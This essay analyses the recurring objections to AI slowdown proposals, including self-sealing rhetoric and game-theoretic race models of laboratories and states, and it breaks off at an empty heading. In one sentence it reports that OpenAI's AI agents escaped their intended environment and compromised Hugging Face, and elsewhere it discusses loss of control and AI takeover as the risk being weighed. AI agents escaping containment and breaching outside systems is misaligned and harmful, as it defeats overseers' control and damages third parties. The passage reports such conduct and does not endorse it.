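# Arguments that no AI slowdown proposal can answer: when they are valid and when they are self-sealing

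## What slowdown proposals ask for and which objections recur

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which developers make AI systems more capable. Most people who propose one fear loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Others think that governments or AI safety researchers need more time. For years the idea had little support, even among people who took the danger seriously. But by September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called the "exponential" growth of AI a warning sign and a reason to slow down (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

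The objections have changed far less than the list of supporters. Critics reply that someone worse will build the technology, that those who abstain lose their influence, that a rival will take the lead, that the timing is wrong, that nobody could enforce an agreement, or that the people asking for a slowdown want it for their own benefit. Any of these can be a good argument, but a speaker can also treat it as one that no fact and no change to the proposal would ever count against. Listeners can easily confuse these two uses of the same objection.

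### Pauses, pacing and moratoria

A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable AI systems. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, asked for six months. In June 2026 Anthropic made a broader appeal for the leading laboratories worldwide to agree to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, the most capable of their day (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The company asked for this because it thought AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

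Pacing means continuing to develop AI, but deliberately below the maximum speed. The main example is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Many of their critics overlooked that they asked for the means to slow down and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

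A moratorium is a ban that lasts until a stated condition is met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A moratorium can also cover an input to AI. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) described a push for a moratorium on data centers as going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives.

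These proposals also differ in who holds back. In unilateral restraint, one party holds back whatever the others do. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In mutual restraint, each party holds back on condition that the others do the same. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have developers pause together when tests of a model reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not specify whether a laboratory should pause while its competitors carry on, and most of the disagreement is over that question.

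*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) sums up the industry's own view that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Taken literally, that is too strong, because OpenAI did slow down alone, partially and briefly, and released a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks. We can learn very little from the August episode about what a laboratory would lose by stopping everything for a year.

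### The six arguments

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts compiled an early list of the reasons that people worried about AI had given her for not trying to slow it down. She began with three from the blogger Scott Alexander. The first is that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. The second is that worldwide coordination looks hopeless, since some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". The third is that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends in the AI companies whose goodwill is useful for safety.

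To these she added others she had heard: delay would gain only a few years, it is impossible to convince enough people, regulators do not understand the technology, safety research goes better when there are more advanced systems to study, advanced AI would reduce other dangers to humanity, and safety-minded people inside AI companies can steer those companies. Together, these include nearly every objection in the later debate except the motive argument, which was probably missing because the people who wanted a slowdown in 2022 had so little to gain from one. That argument became common once AI companies and their employees started asking for a slowdown.

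Most of the recurring objections fit under six headings. Each objection combines a factual claim, a prediction about what someone else will do, and a value judgement. These parts call for different kinds of reply, so it helps to separate them.

| Argument | Factual premise | Prediction about others | Value judgement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: "if we do not build it, someone worse will" | Others have the means to build it | They will build it, about as soon, even if we hold back | It is worse if they build it than if we do | We should build it |
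| Influence: "if we abstain, we lose our say in how it is built" | Only those who build have a real say | The others will go on, and will adjust to what we do | Our say is worth more than the harm of adding to the race | We should take part |
| Lead: "if we slow down, our rival overtakes us, and that is worse than the risk of going fast" | The rival is close enough behind to pass us | It will not slow down when we do | A rival in front is worse than the added risk of speed | We should not slow down |
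| Timing: "it is too early", later "it is too late" | The danger is still remote, or the technology has already spread | Others will still be able to stop later, or will no longer give up what they have | The cost of acting at this moment exceeds the benefit | We should not act now |
| Infeasibility: "a mutual slowdown cannot be agreed, verified or enforced" | No inspection would reveal a breach in time | The rival will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat | A broken agreement is worse than none | We should not seek one |
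| Motive: "those who propose a slowdown do so for their own advantage" | The proposers stand to gain | They will use the rules against competitors | Interested parties deserve no trust | We should reject the proposal |

The replacement argument depends almost entirely on a prediction that is hard to check, because it concerns a world in which the speaker held back. The claim that the replacement would be worse also needs support. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control such systems, the builder's character may hardly matter. Grace also makes this point against the influence argument, saying that if superhuman systems would pursue unacceptable goals regardless, the sentiments of whoever switches them on matter very little. She does not treat that as decisive, and says she would still give up a lot to be present when the decisions are made. Someone who uses the influence argument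 should at least be able to name decisions that their presence changed, and weigh those against whatever their work added to the race.

The factual premise of the lead argument is easier to assess. It depends on the catch-up time, or how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. If a rival needs twelve months and the proposal is for a complete stop of six, the leader is still ahead at the end and the argument fails. (These figures are only illustrative, and a real estimate would have to allow for a follower who copies or steals the leader's results.) A wish to stay ahead also doesn't always count against restraint. Anthropic, for example, presents a lead as a means to mutual restraint. Its essay sketching two scenarios for 2028 argues that if the United States defends its advantage in computing power, democracies will set the rules for AI, and safety talks with China will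 have the best chance of succeeding.

The objection that it is "too early" to slow down can be sensible. Grace concedes that if a developer can delay only for a limited time, it may do better to save that delay for just before systems become dangerous, when safety researchers can study systems more like the dangerous ones. Someone who objects for this reason can say what development they are waiting for.

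The infeasibility argument combines three problems of quite different difficulty: reaching an agreement, verifying compliance and enforcing the terms. Two governments might agree on something they cannot verify, or verify something they cannot enforce. Verification can be imperfect as long as it exposes a breach within the response window, the time a country has to act between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive.

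Grace complains that people imagine coordination as one treaty that binds every country against its own interest, when much restraint happens without a treaty. Her best example is human cloning, which many countries barely pursue, though none needed a promise from the others. She also notes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that nobody can slow a valuable technology, but weaker evidence against the argument about losing the lead to a rival, because no state expected to dominate another by cloning people.

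The motive argument is logically the weakest of the six. That a proposer would profit is a reason to check the proposer's facts and to look hard at who would write the rules, but it does not make the proposal wrong. When "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, critics alleged regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). A slowdown could protect today's leaders from newcomers, but it could also cost employees of fast-growing companies a lot of money. A critic who mentions only one of these interests has not really examined motives.

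### When an argument seals itself

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of objections that recur whatever the proposal. He studied the opposition to three waves of reform: civil rights after the French Revolution, the extension of the vote, and the welfare state. He found the same three theses each time. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing that matters, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier, hard-won achievement.

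All three theses appear in the slowdown debate. The lead argument, that caution leaves the future to the incautious, is a perversity thesis. The infeasibility argument is a futility thesis. The worry that campaigning would wreck good relations between safety researchers and AI companies is a jeopardy thesis. Hirschman thought it difficult to assert perversity and futility together, because a measure can hardly do nothing and also backfire, and he observed that different critics usually make the two arguments. The replacement argument combines them without contradiction, since its claim is that holding back won't stop the system from being built but will mean that someone worse builds it.

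The objections may still be true. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy, and Hirschman calls it remarkable that he foresaw such an outcome so early. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), says that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often just speculation. If an objection follows a familiar pattern, that is only a reason to ask for the evidence.

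*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, is the standard treatment of how people protect beliefs from evidence. They define an immunizing strategy as an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to make it more or less invulnerable to criticism. An epistemic defense mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief's own structure. Conspiracy theories have such a mechanism. In an example from *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020), if an investigation finds no trace of the plot, the believer can conclude that the investigators were part of it. The belief that a rival is racing in secret has the same structure, because good concealment would produce an absence of visible activity.

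Boudry and Braeckman also describe people who switch between a bold claim that is hard to defend and a modest one that is easy to defend. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this "motte and bailey" after a type of medieval castle. In the slowdown debate, the modest claim is that nobody can stop AI forever, and the bold one is that slowing it is pointless. Grace noticed that people readily move from the first claim to the second, as if a temporary delay were no delay at all. Advocates of a slowdown can also switch, by arguing for stopping now and then, when challenged, saying that they only want the tools to stop.

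Still, some resistance to evidence is reasonable. Governments do hide weapons programs, and anyone can reconcile any theory with an awkward observation by adding an assumption. But an honest believer becomes less confident with each added assumption, because a program that is larger and better hidden than first supposed is also less probable. "Self-sealing" therefore describes how someone holds an argument more than the argument itself. An argument is self-sealing when the person holding it would let no observation or change to the proposal count against it.

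The closest parallel is in climate policy. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve ways people justify inaction while accepting that climate change is real. It groups them by whether the speaker denies that acting is our responsibility, that deep change is necessary, that such change is worth the cost, or that it is still possible. One of the twelve is the "free rider" excuse, the claim that others will take advantage of whoever goes first. The paper's example is an Australian politician who said that if his country stopped all its emissions, other countries would emit more. Lamb and colleagues grant that free riding is a real problem, but they object when speakers set unrealistic conditions, so that others must always act before we consider acting.

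The comparison is limited because a country doesn't gain power over its neighbors by emitting more carbon, but it might by having far better AI. The fear of being the first to slow down therefore deserves more weight in the AI debate. The typology also began as a list that the co-authors drew from their own expertise, and they say it cannot show how often people use these arguments or with what effect. They do not dwell on the risk that advocates can label an objection instead of answering it, which would make the typology itself an immunizing strategy.

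Three questions turn the definition into a test for a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

Someone who says that a rival will never slow down should be able to describe what they would expect to see if the rival were about to slow down, even if that evidence would be hard to obtain. They can't do this if they treat an offer to negotiate as a trick, a refusal as proof, and silence as concealment, because then no observation would change their mind.

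The objection "If America slows down, China wins" is about unilateral restraint, which "Pacing the Frontier" does not propose. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, breaks the proposal into three claims: that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The objection contradicts none of them. A critic could make it relevant by arguing that a government with the tools to pace will be tempted to use them unilaterally, but that argument would need its own evidence.

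Acting on a claim can make it true or remove the evidence against it. Hirschman thought that writers who disparaged democracy before the First World War may have helped bring about its collapse in Italy and Germany. A country that races to build AI because it assumes its rival will race gives the rival a reason to do so. A government that never proposes an agreement because it thinks agreement is impossible never finds out whether the other side would have signed.

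Slowdown advocates face the same questions, and the third is uncomfortable for them. They can explain the absence of a disaster whether or not there is a pause, by crediting the pause or by saying that the disaster has not happened yet. In a later article in The American Prospect, Hirschman warned reformers against their own stock arguments, and thought the easiest to give up was the claim that disaster will strike unless we act at once. Advocates of an AI slowdown can hardly give up that claim, because the disaster is their reason for wanting a slowdown. But they can say which test results, or how many years of powerful systems behaving well, would lead them to drop the demand. The moratorium statement of October 2025 gives no measure of "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", so a signatory could always say that these conditions remain unmet.

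### How fair objections rule out everything

Suppose critics claim that it is futile for one party to slow down alone, that it is impossible for all parties to slow down together, that now is too early, and that later will be too late. The first two claims are enough to rule out every slowdown, since a slowdown has to involve one party or several, and so are the last two, since it has to happen now or later.

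Every slowdown proposal can be rejected even if each critic is reasonable. Three advisers might all want a slowdown but disagree about which kind to accept. One would accept only a unilateral pause, because she thinks treaties are unenforceable. Another would accept only a treaty now, and the third only a treaty after some clear warning sign. If they voted on each option, each would lose two to one. Something similar happened in July 2026. The criticisms that The AI Daily Brief listed included naivety about China and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. A laboratory that responded to the complaint by stopping on its own would be open to the charge of naivety.

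People can also reject every option because they treat doubts as certainties. Suppose someone gives each of the four claims a 60% chance of being true and treats them as independent. No slowdown can work if both claims in at least one of the two pairs are true, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.6²)², or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that some form of slowdown could succeed, which may be worth an attempt if the stakes are high. With 80% for each claim, that chance falls to about 13%. The claims are surely not independent (a rival too hostile to sign a treaty is also more likely to exploit a unilateral pause), so the exact figures mean little. But the objection to each option can be more likely right than wrong, and the objections together can still fall well short of showing that nothing would work.

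Advocates can also narrow the options. Stern (2020) points out in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that people who want climate action sometimes delay it by insisting on transformational change and excluding smaller steps. Someone who rejects pacing AI development because they think only a complete ban is safe does much the same.

Sometimes the whole set of objections to a slowdown is hard to answer because it is correct. Physicists are right to reject every design for a perpetual motion machine, and they can say exactly what would prove them wrong, namely a machine that keeps running. AI could turn out to be cheap to develop in secret and decisive for whoever has it first. Restraint by one party would then be futile and an agreement unenforceable, however carefully anyone drafted it. Someone who believes that no slowdown could work can fairly say so as a single claim, if they also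 say what evidence about rivals, detection and catch-up times would show it to be mistaken.

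## When a rival's racing is a reason to race: the game-theoretic models

The argument "they will build it anyway, so we should build it first" is missing a premise. A rival's racing gives us a reason to race only if racing would leave us better off than holding back, which depends on what each side gains or loses under every combination of choices. Game theory represents these gains and losses as payoffs, numbers that stand for how good an outcome is for each player. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player is making its best response, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone, even if the outcome is disastrous for both.

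### Grace's three games

In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace asked which game the players are in. She began with an ordinary arms race. Each side holds ten units of wealth, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that ends up better armed takes everything the other has. Against an unarmed rival, a side that builds gains 9 units instead of 0. Against an armed rival, it loses 1 instead of 10. So each side builds regardless of what the other does, and both finish one unit poorer than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

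In her second game, the "suicide race", building by either side destroys everything. A builder loses its ten units plus the cost of building, so a rival's building is no reason to build. Few people are that pessimistic. In the third game, building destroys everything with some probability, and otherwise the arms race plays out as before. Grace set this probability at 50%. Treating it as a variable, *p*, shows where one kind of game turns into another. The table gives each side's expected gain or loss, calculated from her payoffs.

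| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0 for both | −10 for us, 9 − 20*p* for the rival |
| **We build** | 9 − 20*p* for us, −10 for the rival | −1 − 10*p* for both |

A lone builder gives up 1 unit to build, then gains 10 if the world survives and loses 10 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of destruction. The side that held back loses 10 either way, through conquest or destruction. If both build, neither conquers the other, but each gives up 1 unit and shares the risk of destruction.

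If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only when *p* is below 0.45, but if the rival builds, it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.9. Below 0.45 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9 it is a coordination game (a stag hunt), in which each player wants to do what the other does. Grace's own 50% falls in this range. Above 0.9 nobody should build, whatever anyone else does.

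Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual building at every value of *p*, because 0 is always better than −1 − 10*p*. "They will build anyway" can therefore be a sound reason to race over a wide range of risk, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement under which they would not build. Someone who moves from "we can't stop alone" to "a treaty would be bad for us" is making a second claim that this game does not support.

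What an agreement has to achieve depends on the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so the agreement needs inspection and some penalty. In the coordination game, neither side wants to cheat if the other keeps its word, so the agreement has to make each side confident enough that the other will. With Grace's payoffs, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 0.9/*p* − 1. This threshold falls as both sides come to see the technology as more dangerous, from 80% when *p* is 0.5 to about 29% when *p* is 0.7.

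These thresholds depend on the models' assumptions. In Grace's game, the chance of ruin is the same with two builders as with one. If each project carries an independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one of them destroys everything is 1 − (1 − *p*)², and building in response to a rival who builds is the better choice only when *p* is below about 0.68. The real risk probably lies between these two cases, since two projects that use the same flawed method would tend to fail together.

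The game also models AI only as a weapon. Suppose instead that safe AI brings ten units of benefit to each side, whoever builds it. If a rival holds back, building is then the better choice up to a risk of about 0.63. Below a risk of 0.45, an agreement never to build AI would leave both sides worse off than a race. But most slowdown proposals would postpone the benefits, not give them up, so they should be judged by comparing what is lost by waiting with the risk that waiting removes.

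Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model that comparison for two companies. Each chooses how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike that ends both companies' profits, and it becomes no less likely as the gap grows. At low risk, both companies earn more by racing, and no equilibrium keeps them at a safe pace. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. At high risk, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In one numerical example, where safety advances at half the maximum development speed, the boundaries between these three levels of risk are equivalent to constant disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

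So racing can suit both competitors, which never happens in Grace's original games. But the companies in this model count only their own lost profits, and the public would lose much more. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

### People who race and games that are races

Companies and governments are in fact hurrying, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but anyone there to win has a bad strategy. In her main image, several cities are each dragging a large wooden horse through their own gates, anxious to get the contents before their enemies do, and nobody knows whether the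 horses hold treasure or soldiers. Knowing that other cities are doing this is not enough to make it wise to join them.

The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to stop. Both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race. If rivals are hurrying because they have misjudged the danger, or only because they expect everyone else to hurry, better information or a credible offer might change what they do. In an earlier essay for Time, Grace also pointed out that somebody can get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

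A rival's speed doesn't show whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, since racing can be an equilibrium in both. It is more useful to ask what the rival would do if others stopped. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, faced a question of this kind at the World Economic Forum in January 2026: would he support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join it? He answered "I think so", and Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. Their answers fit a coordination game, but they are weak evidence because a chief executive loses nothing by saying such a thing on a stage.

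### From a race between laboratories to four strategic worlds

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how the model works. Several teams each have a capability level and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 that chooses safety 0.2 and scores 0.4. The winner's safety level determines the chance of avoiding a disaster, in which every team's payoff is zero.

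Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety a little, and each cut gives the others a reason to cut theirs. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the other teams also increases the danger.

That last result seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest internal models. The difference is in how often the players choose. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so it can use what it knows about its rivals' progress only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that it sees speeding up. Transparency between AI developers is more likely to help if they can still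 respond to what they learn.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2013 model to two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each of which either races toward superintelligence or pauses. The main change is that a disaster can be far worse than losing to a hated enemy, whereas in the 2013 model it was at worst equally bad.

Their game has four variables. The capability gap is the Frontrunner's lead, which is zero when the rivals are equal. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the state that loses a safe race gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be, and both states bear it whoever caused it. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck, rather than the lead, determines who wins the race.

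A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses avoids this risk, but its capability effectively drops by 0.15. If the rivals are equally matched and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing one has about an 82% chance of winning.

The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median estimates of extinction itself are often around 5%, but Roussel and colleagues chose a higher figure to cover other permanent disasters. They admit that such surveys are very uncertain.

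From these ingredients their appendix derives how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. Write *s* for the probability that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), *L* for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ. A state facing a rival that pauses will also pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, the state will pause only if

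*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

The Frontrunner and the Laggard have different values of *L*, so there are four thresholds, which divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause, as in Grace's middle range. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the Frontrunner is frightened enough and far enough ahead to pause, while the Laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The table shows each world's boundaries in four cases, calculated from the appendix formulas.

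| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

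If the winner takes everything and the lead mostly decides who wins, a government with an equal rival should race when it thinks losing control of AI would be only about as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks losing control would be five times as bad, it should pause if its rival also pauses. If it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad, it should pause even if its rival doesn't. These thresholds are lower when the result of the race is less certain or the winner takes less from the loser.

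The last row best supports the worry here that a responsible leader will be overtaken. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the rival keeps racing even though the leader holds back. But holding back isn't a mistake for the leader, because its lead is larger than the speed it gives up, it still has about a 62% chance of winning, and it prefers those odds to adding its own 15% risk.

Changing the assumed 15% risk has a mixed effect, because in this model a more dangerous race is also a faster one. With a risk of 5%, and equal rivals as in the first row, Trust would run from about 2.9 to 5.2. States would have to fear catastrophe more than at 15% for a mutual pause to be stable, but less for one of them to pause alone.

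In all four worlds, both states do better when both pause than when both race, but the model partly assumes this. In the model, pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, and two states that pause still end up with a safe superintelligence and a winner. Such a pause is closer to slow and careful development than to the ban on superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend. A state that expected to win would give up more by accepting a real ban, and would probably want something in return. Roussel and colleagues also note that the model has only two states, that each chooses only once, and that the race ends when one wins. They expect that with more players, a moratorium would be stable under fewer conditions. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a ban, but the thresholds do follow from the stated payoffs.

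### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the coordination game without quantifying the risk. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises and ask what else follows.

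If so, a rival that sees decisive defeat coming has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers that it hopes will not start a larger war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not have noticed what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The builder might hide the project, which is difficult when the project needs enormous data centers. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has a lead that would give them time for safety.

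They argue that the same premises make loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat every army is the worst kind to lose control of. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the builder keeps control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

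Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody came to rule the world by "winning" electricity or the automobile, and a country two years behind in AI would ordinarily have somewhat worse AI. Being first is decisive only if AI improves itself explosively past some threshold, and then there would be no time to correct a system that had gone wrong. He objects to people who dismiss the danger by calling AI just another technology, but refuse any delay because there is a race to win.

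Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that builds alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reading assumes their table lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. This is why they think even far from perfect inspection could be enough. But the 11% threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint five times as much as building alone. With Grace's payoffs and a 50% risk, the threshold was 80%.

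Their argument is also weaker against cheating on an agreement than against racing. Some of the danger they describe comes from haste, and a state that builds alone while its rival keeps the agreement could take more care than it would in an open race. Breaking the agreement may therefore be more tempting than the dangers of a race suggest. The state would still risk an attack if its rival found out, and it would still face the threat to its own institutions. Their premises don't settle whether these risks are large enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

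### The best case for racing

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would be right, given its own beliefs, to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds, it has a 90% chance of keeping control and a 10% chance of losing it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build, ending in either lost control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% chance, so the United States builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the comparison.

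*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a stronger case. Tan argues that once a race is under way, even the prospect of a very large catastrophe won't deter states from racing, because a state that waits suffers just as much if its rival causes the catastrophe. The harm therefore cancels out when a state compares acting with waiting, leaving only the prize for being first. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it on average. He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, since they leave the prize intact.

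The same cancellation happens in Grace's game. Suppose that extinction is ten times as bad as conquest, so that each side would lose 100 units instead of 10. If the rival holds back, building is then the better choice only when *p* is below about 0.08. If the rival builds, the limit is still 0.9, because we risk losing the 100 units whether or not we build too. So even a government that greatly fears extinction can have a reason to race if it is sure that its rival is racing.

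That reasoning holds only if our project adds no danger. If each project carries an independent risk, and extinction still counts as a loss of 100, building in response to a rival who builds is the better choice only when *p* is below about 0.09. Someone who thinks that extinction would be far worse than defeat, and who still says "they will build it anyway", therefore has to say how much risk a second project adds, because in this game the answer can lower the limit from 90% to 9%.

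Tan contrasts his result with work by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. They study the choice before a race begins, and find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, which fits some situations but is a large assumption in others. Although his is the strongest mathematical case for racing, he proposes making racing less attractive by having developers pay for unsafe deployment and the winner share the prize.

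Another argument for racing is that a lead would give the leading country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan works only if China does not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or loses a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The plan also needs a US government that would actually use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A lead is still useful to a government that means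 to use it this way, but one large enough to give the United States a comfortable margin is also large enough to alarm China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing is the best response. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They set out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and then challenge its payoffs. They argue that racing increases several dangers, that its rewards may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues add that the reward might be small because espionage could make any lead short-lived, and because some analysts think nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. The opponent's reaction is a problem for every model in which both sides choose at the same moment, because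 such a model treats the rival's choice as fixed when we make ours.

Some people accept that racing will probably end in disaster and still want to race. Grace reports friends who argued that if there is even a very small chance of surviving, and our side's values are a little better, the whole future depends on who wins in the case where we survive. She answered with a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one setting, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and the opponent would sometimes spoil the future even after building safe AI. Our safety research is half as useful to the opponent as to us, and putting all our effort into safety leaves us no chance of winning. Our best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because making the likely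 winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely ourselves. Grace uses this example to show that intuition is a poor guide to when racing makes sense, without claiming that the example is realistic.

The simplest justification for racing is that the rival will not stop on any terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each company must allow for the chance that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If the companies have too little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, racing to disaster and stopping at once are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped first, and only much faster detection restores early stopping.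 So even a small group of advisers could do a lot of damage by wrongly convincing their government that the other side is fanatical.

### Assumed payoffs and perceived risk

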